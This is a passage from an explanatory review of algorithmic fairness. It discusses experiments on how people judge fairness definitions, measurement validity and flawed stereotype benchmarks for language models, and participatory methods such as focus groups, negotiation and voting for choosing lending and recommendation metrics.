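Later work suggests that support for affirmative action by algorithms depends on people's politics or race. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, ran two experiments with 1,193 people in total. Participants of all political views liked algorithms that treated groups alike and disliked ones that favoured historically privileged groups. They disagreed about algorithms that favoured historically marginalised groups. In hiring, liberals rated these as highly as the neutral ones, while conservatives rated them as badly as the discriminatory ones. In bail decisions, racial minorities and the majority disagreed about them. Telling some participants beforehand that the system had long been unjust to certain groups didn't change their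 opinions of the algorithms.

More specific information about a gap does seem to affect how people judge fairness. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, by Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), tested how people respond to infra-marginality, the argument that unequal error rates may reflect real differences between groups. Each of 85 participants answered 28 questions about a system that detects cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". Participants might read that a model trained only on Race A is 88% accurate, one trained only on Race B is 78% accurate, and Race A has three times as much training data. They then rated the fairness of three possible final models.

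| Final model | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Equal, at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Unequal, as before | 88% | 78% |

If the separate models were equally accurate, participants rated both equal options higher than the unequal one. If the question didn't mention the separate models' accuracy, they preferred equal accuracy at the higher level. But if the separate models differed in accuracy, the unequal option had the highest average rating. It was rated clearly higher than equal accuracy at the average level, but its lead over equal accuracy at the higher level was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

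The amount of training data also affected the ratings. When the race with more accurate predictions had much more data, ratings of the three options didn't differ significantly, perhaps because people thought better data could close the accuracy gap. When that race had less data, a lack of data could not explain the gap, and people again tended to prefer the unequal model.

The unequal model did surprisingly well, given that equal accuracy at the higher level is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants judged each option against the accuracy of the original models. Participants may also have doubted that a final model could reach 88% accuracy for both races, and so given a higher rating to the result that seemed more realistic. If so, their ratings don't show that they thought Race B should have a less accurate test.

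The sample was also unusual, because the researchers recruited through a computer science department, graduate dormitories and LinkedIn groups about data science. Of the 85 participants, 52 rated their knowledge of machine learning above the midpoint of the scale. Another 295 people started the survey but either didn't finish or failed checks for careful answers. Participants answered between November 2023 and January 2024.

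### Why the findings disagree

Demographic parity was the best match for people's judgments in Srivastava and colleagues' study, but nobody chose it in the credit study.

| Study | What people did | Definitions or options available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Chose the more discriminatory of two algorithms | Four definitions, which most participants never saw | Demographic parity fitted best |
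| Saxena and colleagues | Rated ways to divide a loan | Three ways to divide the money | Proportional split |
| Harrison and colleagues | Compared two models | Two of four properties at a time | Equal false positive rates over equal accuracy |
| Tong and colleagues | Rated three models | Two equal levels of accuracy and one unequal | Depended on existing differences |
| Luo and colleagues | Chose a definition for each feature | Eight definitions, or their own | Flip test most popular; nobody chose demographic parity |

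The most likely explanation is that the two studies offered different options. The most popular choice in the credit study was the flip test, which wasn't one of Srivastava and colleagues' four definitions. Someone who believes that race should make no difference to a decision could choose the flip test in the credit study. In the crime study, the only information this person would have about each defendant was race, sex and whether the defendant reoffended. They might therefore look for a racial pattern in the predictions, and the program would then match them to demographic parity. One participant matched in this way had complained that an algorithm "expected only black females to reoffend". That complaint doesn't show that the participant would want equal selection rates if the groups reoffended at different rates.

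The same problem makes it hard to compare the two studies of criminal justice. Harrison and colleagues' participants favoured equal false positive rates, but this definition was also missing from Srivastava and colleagues' main experiment. Suppose two algorithms assess five Black and five white defendants, and two of each group reoffend. Both algorithms correctly flag all four reoffenders, but the first also wrongly flags two Black defendants, and the second wrongly flags one defendant of each race. People would call the first algorithm more discriminatory whether they compared selection rates, because it flags four Black defendants and two white ones, or false positive rates, because both of its mistakes are about Black defendants.

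Srivastava and colleagues also ran a version that included false positive rates as an option but left out demographic parity. Most participants' answers then didn't clearly fit any definition. This suggests that false positive rates alone can't explain the original answers, but the researchers never tested the two definitions directly against each other.

The tasks also required different amounts of calculation. A participant can compare selection rates among ten defendants by counting predictions, but to compare false negative rates they must first pick out the people who reoffended, then count the mistakes in each group. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) warns that tasks of this kind assume people can work out group percentages in their heads, which even college-educated people often can't. Some participants may therefore have relied on the easiest comparison. The drop to 9 of 20 in the cancer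 version with displayed disparities fits this explanation, but the result of 17 of 20 in the crime version doesn't. Harrison and colleagues instead showed the rates as bar charts. Van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) found in *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors* that the choice of chart can itself change how fair a model seems, based on a study of 80 participants.

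Wording may have had a similar effect. The question "Which algorithm is more discriminatory?" draws attention to differences between groups. The phrase "mistakenly denied bail" instead emphasizes an injustice against an individual, which may have increased support for equal false positive rates. Participants in the credit study were also told about each definition's limitations, unlike those in Srivastava and colleagues' study.

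People may choose a definition by name that doesn't match what they want. One participant in the credit study chose equalized odds for foreign workers, but explained that applicants should have the same chance whether their credit was good or bad, and that foreign workers should get good ratings "at the same rates as people in the native population". That sounds more like demographic parity. No participant chose demographic parity, but if others had the same difficulty, this result overstates how strongly participants opposed it.

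Information about causes could also explain the difference between the two studies. In the credit study, people could see each borrower's features and diagrams of how the features were related, which gave them possible reasons for a gap in approval rates, such as differences in savings. Srivastava and colleagues' participants had no such details. Tong and colleagues' results suggest that people are more willing to accept a gap when they see a reason for it, although their experiment was about accuracy rather than selection rates.

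Differences in stakes are a weaker explanation for the conflicting results, because Srivastava and colleagues and Harrison and colleagues both asked about criminal defendants. In a separate survey, Srivastava and colleagues found that people cared more about overall accuracy, and less about equality, when mistakes were more serious. But the most equal algorithm in that survey was 86% accurate for both sexes, while another was 90% accurate for women and 92% for men, so people who rejected the equal algorithm may have been objecting to its lower accuracy for both sexes. Participants in all of these studies also had no personal stake in the outcome.

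### What a decisive study would need

A study could settle the disagreement by taking people from the same population and having some choose between pairs of algorithms while others choose a definition from a list. Both tasks would need to cover the same definitions, including demographic parity, equal false positive rates and the flip test, in cases where these definitions lead to different answers. Participants would also need to see the results of the flip test, since labels and predictions alone can't show them.

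The researchers would also have to vary the wording and the information about causes separately. Half the participants might read that two groups repay loans at different rates because employers exclude one of them, while the other half read no explanation. If everyone who read the explanation also saw a different chart, the researchers couldn't tell whether the explanation or the chart had changed their minds.

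Before giving an opinion, each participant would have to apply the definitions to new examples. Researchers would need to test the questions in advance and should state each definition in its clearest form, such as "equal shares of qualified people get offers". They could then compare the preferences of participants who understood the definitions with those of participants who didn't. They should report both, because dropping everyone who answered the questions incorrectly would probably leave a more educated sample.

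Such a study would also need many more people than the credit study's 26. Researchers would need about 200 people per version to reliably distinguish 10% support for demographic parity in one version from 20% in another. Some participants should be people these decisions affect, such as loan applicants or former defendants.

In the earlier results, people favoured demographic parity when comparing algorithms but the flip test when choosing from a list. Much of this conflict could come from misunderstanding if only the people who understood the definitions had consistent preferences across the two tasks. If people who understood them still showed the same split, the task would be shaping their answers.

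## Ways to connect what people say to what is measured

A lender that wants to act on people's views of fairness has to operationalize them, which means turning them into something it can count. Social scientists have long done this because they study things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence and social class. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought social scientists' methods, known as measurement theory, to machine learning.

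### Defining, measuring and testing

In measurement theory, a construct is an idea that people want to measure. Many American school districts, for example, use changes in pupils' test scores to estimate how effective their teachers are. Teacher effectiveness is the construct, and the calculation from test scores is its operationalization. Jacobs and Wallach ask developers to define the construct, explain how they turned it into numbers, and test whether the numbers are reliable and valid.

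A reliable measure gives the same result when the thing it measures hasn't changed. One respected New York teacher with over 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although teaching hardly ever changes that much in a year. The British benefits system Universal Credit had a similar fault. It added up the wages that reached a claimant's account within a one-month window, so it could count monthly payments of £1,000 on March 30 and April 29 as a monthly income of £2,000. The developers could have found the error by moving the window a few days and recalculating.

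A valid measure captures the construct and not something else. *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, a 2022 paper on language software, explains why researchers should test reliability and validity separately. If a measure of bias is unreliable, they may be able to keep their idea of the bias and find a better way to measure it, but an invalid measure may mean that the idea itself needs more work.

### Two teams and one loan dataset

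Suppose two teams check the claim "this loan dataset is fair", and both take it to mean that the labels are equally accurate for both groups. As in the earlier example, Group B's branches write off a loan after one missed payment, while Group A's wait three months. The first team checks what borrowers went on to pay and finds that none of Group A's labels are wrong, but 10% of Group B's are. The second team asks other clerks at the same branches to relabel the files, and the new labels all match the old ones. The second team's measure is reliable, but it shows only whether clerks follow their own branch's rule. The teams can settle their disagreement with evidence because they mean the same thing by "fair".

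Two other teams measure fairness by the gap in base rates, which is 30 points (60% against 30%), and both call the dataset unfair. One team thinks the gap comes from bad record-keeping, while the other thinks it reflects past injustice. Once the lender corrects the labels, Group B's base rate rises to 40% and the gap falls to 20 points. The first team is satisfied because the records are accurate, but the second is not. The teams used the same measure but meant different things by fairness, so checking more records won't resolve their disagreement.

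Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects. The table applies them to the measure that compares labels with later payments.

| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | If 90% of labels seem wrong, the team has probably matched the wrong accounts |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Bank records may leave out repayments in cash |
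| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other, tested measures of the same thing? | Borrowers' receipts should show similar error rates |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up a different construct? | One group's "errors" may only be missing files |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that went into neither the labels nor the check? | The group with more wrong labels should win more complaints about its credit records |
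| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-founded claims about the construct? | Branches that write off loans sooner should have more errors |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | The lender might close the branches with the most errors, which all serve Group B |

Validity is a matter of degree, so a measure can do well on some of these checks and badly on others. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models that grade other models' answers.

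Fairness is especially hard to measure because people hold conflicting ideas of it. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the best-known disputes over formulas, including the one about COMPAS, are disputes about values. Equal precision and equal error rates express different ideas of fairness, and arguing about them in mathematical terms hides the choice from the people it affects. This is true of many disputes, but not all. The premise of the infra-marginality argument is that lenders should treat people with the same risk alike, and its conclusion is that error rates are a poor measure of whether they do. That is a disagreement about measurement, and better data on risk could help resolve it.

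### Stereotype tests with faulty sentences

Two widely used tests of language models, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, show what can happen when researchers skip these checks. Both contain sentences written in a stereotypical and an "anti-stereotypical" version. Zhang and colleagues count 16,995 items in StereoSet, which cover gender, race, profession and religion. CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs.

To score a sentence, CrowS-Pairs hides each word in turn, measures the probability the model assigns to that word given the others, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. The version with the higher total counts as the one the model prefers. A model's score is the share of pairs in which it prefers the stereotype.

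Researchers disagree on the ideal score. According to *RobustDebias* (2026), a model without bias prefers the stereotype in half the pairs. Zhang and colleagues write that a fair model should rank the anti-stereotype higher. A model that preferred the anti-stereotype in 90% of pairs would be close to ideal by Zhang and colleagues' standard but strongly biased by that of *RobustDebias*.

In 2021, a team led by Su Lin Blodgett, who also led the survey of 146 papers described earlier, examined how well these tests measure stereotyping. The team listed 22 common pitfalls, including unclear ideas of what a stereotype is, poorly matched sentences, and faulty ways of turning a stereotype into a sentence pair.

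*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) gives examples from the test sentences about gender. One item offers "caring" and "hate" as ways to complete "My mother is the most ... person I know". Any model with good grammar will choose "caring", and the test counts this as a stereotype. Another item, about whether a young or an old grandfather spoils his grandchildren, concerns age rather than gender. A high score on such items is little evidence of what a model has learned about women and men.

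Zakizadeh and Pilehvar started with 462 items about gender from the two benchmarks. They removed some and edited or split others, which left 410. In the repaired version, the two sentences in each pair differ only in gender, as in "My mother/father is the most caring person I know". They then tested whether the two benchmarks ranked a set of models in the same order, which is a check of convergent validity. The correlation between the rankings was 0.33 for the original items and 0.45 for the repaired ones, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

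Much of the remaining disagreement came from the choice of stereotypes. StereoSet has more items about personality, while CrowS-Pairs has more about behaviour, such as who washes the dishes. When Zakizadeh and Pilehvar balanced the types of stereotype in both tests, the correlation rose to 0.67. Balancing them also improved content validity, because each test had covered only part of the construct.

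These results come from a small set of older models, many of them altered versions of one another, and cover only gender. Agreement between the tests also doesn't prove that either is right. Jacobs and Wallach warn that checking one measure against another that nobody has properly validated can create false confidence. For example, two scores for the risk of reoffending may agree because both rely on arrests.

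*StereoDetect* (2025) modified part of StereoSet to build a new dataset, because StereoSet had "many pitfalls". *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) added an "unknown" option to CrowS-Pairs and pointed out that a low bias score doesn't show that a model is capable or useful. For example, a model that chose between the sentences in each pair at random would score about 50%, which many papers treat as perfect.

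Researchers still use the original tests. *RobustDebias* acknowledges problems with CrowS-Pairs but includes it because it is widely used. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) credits StereoSet with "a robust evaluation framework". Using a common test makes results comparable, but if the items are faulty, researchers may be comparing models' grammar or vocabulary rather than their bias.

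### From a bad experience to a metric

The makers of these tests started with their own idea of the harm, but researchers can also start with people who have experienced it. For *Recommend Me?*, Smith, Satwani and colleagues (2024) held four focus groups with six people who post videos or art online and seven who use dating apps. In each group, participants described how the software had treated them, listed what felt unfair, set goals, wrote a definition of fairness, and designed a metric. They had to say what data the metric needed, which groups it compared, and what result would be fair enough.

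One participant had asked a dating app to show her only women, but men kept seeing and liking her profile. Her goals included an "accurate audience" for each profile, and her metric counted the categorically incompatible profiles an app showed a user. Another participant thought an app would be fair if a profile reached at least 50% to 60% of the people its owner wanted to meet.

Several dating app users complained about being shown to the wrong people, which in one case had led to racist messages. An outside expert might easily have missed this complaint, because research on recommendation software often treats more exposure as fairer. The video makers and artists mostly did want more exposure.

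The exercise also exposed disagreements that a metric couldn't resolve. An illustrator wanted Instagram to ban AI-generated art, but another member of the same group made AI-generated art and thought a ban would be unfair. Some metrics were too vague to use. One participant required groups' average exposure to be "within 5% of each other", which could mean a gap of at most 5 percentage points or a ratio of at least 0.95. If posts reached 10% of one group's followers and 6% of another's, the result would pass the first test and fail the second. The study shows that people can propose metrics, but nobody tried the metrics on a real platform, so it doesn't show whether they work.

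Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, used a similar method inside an organisation, the charity Kiva. Its website recommends small loans, mostly to people in poorer communities, for the public to fund. Nine employees took part in three workshops, and the participants in each workshop agreed on three indicators of fairness. The most popular were how many loans that are about to expire or nearly complete get funded, and how many lenders lend again.

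No workshop could combine its indicators into an overall judgment of fairness, because nobody knew how improving one would affect the others. The number of returning lenders is also a questionable measure of fairness. One employee argued that these lenders help borrowers by funding more loans, but their number could rise while borrowers in one country got nothing. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues want Kiva to use the indicators to start discussions between departments, which is safer than using them to declare the system fair.

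### Building rules, negotiating and voting

Loan applicants can also build criteria one at a time. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, the follow-up credit study described earlier, Luo and colleagues first asked participants for their own ideas of fairness, so that the standard metrics would not shape them. Participants then saw cards explaining eight metrics and built their rules in a program. They could join metrics with "and" or "or", give them weights, or set one as a fallback for another. They could also write a new formula by choosing conditions from menus. One participant's formula was the share rated "good" among foreign workers who had repaid this loan but been late with earlier ones. If the program couldn't express an idea, a researcher wrote the code during the session. Participants could then see immediately whether the model met their rule.

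This method stays close to what each person means, but it leaves a lender with 18 people's separate rules. *EARN Fairness*, an earlier study by Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024), addressed that problem with a four-step process: explain, ask, review and negotiate. Eighteen people without AI training took part, again with a credit model. In individual sessions, each learned about eight metrics, ranked their three favourites, set tolerances and gave reasons. Small teams then reviewed the definitions, compared their choices and tried to find a metric everyone could accept.

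Luo and colleagues report that the process helped people express and negotiate their preferences. The reasons behind those preferences matter because two people who want different metrics may share a worry that a third metric would address. But every participant was a potential borrower, so agreement among them shows little about whether they could agree with a lender, who would have to pay for the extra defaults.

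In *FairPlay*, a game by Behzad, Singh and colleagues (2025), players take on opposing roles and don't need to agree on a definition of fairness. They see a diagram with arrows showing how the features in an invented hiring dataset influence one another and the decision to hire. They take turns strengthening or weakening the arrows, such as the one from gender to hiring, and the program changes the labels in the data to match. Four groups of five people played as the employer, the manager, a hiring agency, coworkers and a union representative. The groups usually agreed to stop after about five rounds.

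None of the five roles was a job applicant, although applicants have the most to lose. The game also gives every player equal influence, which employers seldom do. The finished dataset no longer records who the company hired, so users need to know what the players changed and why.

Voting can replace negotiation when there are too many decisions to discuss. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues used this approach in WeBuildAI (2019), a framework they applied to food donations. Participants compared possible recipients, and a program learned a model of each person's preferences. The models then voted on the participants' behalf about who should receive each donation.

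The choice of voting rule can change the result. Suppose five people's models rank three policies for the lender: its original model, the alternative proposed by the applicant's expert, and equal selection rates. Three models rank them in that order. The other two put the alternative first, equal selection rates second and the original last. If only first choices count, the original wins by three votes to two. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, the alternative wins with 7 points, against 6 for the original and 2 for equal selection rates. Under the points system, a policy that every model ranks first or second can beat one that a narrow majority ranks first.

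### Making dataset makers say what they mean

People can only write good rules if the data are described accurately. The codes for foreign workers are reversed in the older German credit data, which the 2026 study used, so a rule that protected people marked as foreign workers would mostly protect Germans. Good documentation would reveal this error, but more consultation would not.

In 2018, researchers proposed standard forms for describing datasets, including "datasheets" and "nutrition labels". Zhao and colleagues found that dataset makers often still leave out basic facts. Of 21 datasets that collected examples directly from the real world, 13 lacked information on who collected the data, where and when. The dataset was the main contribution of only 40 of the 135 papers they reviewed, so the other papers had limited space to describe theirs.

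Zhao and colleagues advise dataset makers to define terms like "diversity" concretely before collecting any data. The makers of one image dataset wanted "geodiversity" because earlier collections contained too many American and European pictures, so they hired photographers in 63 countries. Readers can check whether the pictures match that aim, but a claim to include "diverse scenarios" is much harder to check until the makers say whether they mean different places, objects or cultures.

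The same advice works for "bias". The lender could write that Group B's branches recorded defaults too early, making about 10 of the group's 100 labels wrong (statistical bias). It could add that exclusion from steady jobs also lowered Group B's repayment rate, and that the lender has not tried to correct for this (societal bias). Readers would then know that the lender could fix the first problem by checking its files, while the second depends on a moral judgment.

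Documentation helps only if people read it. Researchers have continued to use sex as a protected attribute in the German data despite the notes about its mixed-up column. A journal or conference could require authors to state which notes they consulted, but it would still need reviewers to check those statements.

### Objections to asking people

The comprehension tests showed that many people misapply the formal definitions even after an explanation, so they may choose a metric that doesn't do what they want. In both of the credit studies by Luo and colleagues, people got explanations and could explore the metrics themselves, but this takes a lot of time. Sessions in the 2026 study lasted about 95 minutes per person. Researchers can instead ask people to judge results and then infer the metric, but *EARN Fairness* warns that this hides the metrics and may match people with one they don't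 support. A practical compromise would be to show people a case in which their chosen metric and a similar one lead to different decisions, and ask which decision they meant.

Even people who understand their choice may want something unjust. Smith and colleagues give the example of dating apps, whose users may prefer partners of particular races. Some researchers think the apps should sometimes override such preferences, while several participants thought ignoring their stated preferences was unfair. The usual response is to let people choose only among options that respect the law and basic rights. This prevents the worst results, but somebody still has to set the limits, and a legal rule can be unjust. Curto and Comim recommend paying special attention to groups vulnerable to discrimination when deciding who takes part, which at least makes it harder for a majority to overlook them.

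A more serious problem is that organisations can consult people and then ignore them. Mona Sloane and colleagues called this "participation-washing" in 2020. According to *Recommending With, Not For* (2025), people participate fully only if they have as much authority as the designers to decide whether a system is good enough to use. Curto and Comim go further and want participants to be able to conclude, before any work starts, that nobody should build the system. But in their process the developers choose the participants, so a company could pick people who are likely to agree.

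By that standard, participants in most of these studies had little power. The credit models and the hiring data were for research only, and the focus groups had no authority over Instagram or the dating apps. At Kiva, employees spoke for borrowers who were not present. These studies can show which methods help people express themselves, but not whether a company would act on an inconvenient answer. The company would have to commit to that in advance, for example by agreeing not to launch a model that fails the participants' criteria.

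Some complaints can't be measured by any metric of a model's decisions. In 2019, Andrew Selbst and colleagues described a "framing trap", in which researchers study a model and its data but leave out the people and institutions around it. Jacobs and Wallach likewise note that the usual formulas work "within the boundaries of a single computational system". Equal error rates in a risk score don't measure whether judges follow the score or whether the jail where defendants are held is humane. Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated*, criticise researchers who use COMPAS data to demonstrate new methods without accounting for the complexities of criminal justice.

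Researchers can answer part of this objection by measuring more of the system. A lender could count how many refused applicants receive an explanation and how many win an appeal. But if people object to having a computer judge them at all, better metrics won't resolve the objection, and the lender has to decide whether to use the model.

### The case for formulas

Fairness metrics are useful despite these problems. A lender that promises only to "treat everyone fairly" can defend almost any decision. If it promises that selection rates will differ by no more than 10 points, and then approves 56% of Group A and 38% of Group B, anyone with the records can see that it has broken the promise. Luo and colleagues note that metrics help people check whether a system meets a requirement and repair it if it doesn't. Metrics also let people compare lenders, or compare this year's model with last year's.

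A bad measure is also easier to criticise when it is defined exactly. Blodgett's team could list the faults in the stereotype tests because the tests' creators had published the sentences and scoring rules. Nobody could do the same with a company's private opinion that its model avoids stereotypes.

People may start trying to improve the metric rather than the fairness it is meant to measure. One participant in Smith and colleagues' study feared that developers would treat a metric as "the final step" and stop caring about experiences it doesn't capture. Another pointed out that a platform could meet its target by driving a group away. The lender could do this too, by closing a branch in Group B's district. If 32 people whom the model would have refused no longer applied, the lender would approve 38 of 68 applicants from Group B, or 56%, the same as in Group A. It would meet demographic parity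 without making any more loans, and an auditor would notice only by also counting the applications.
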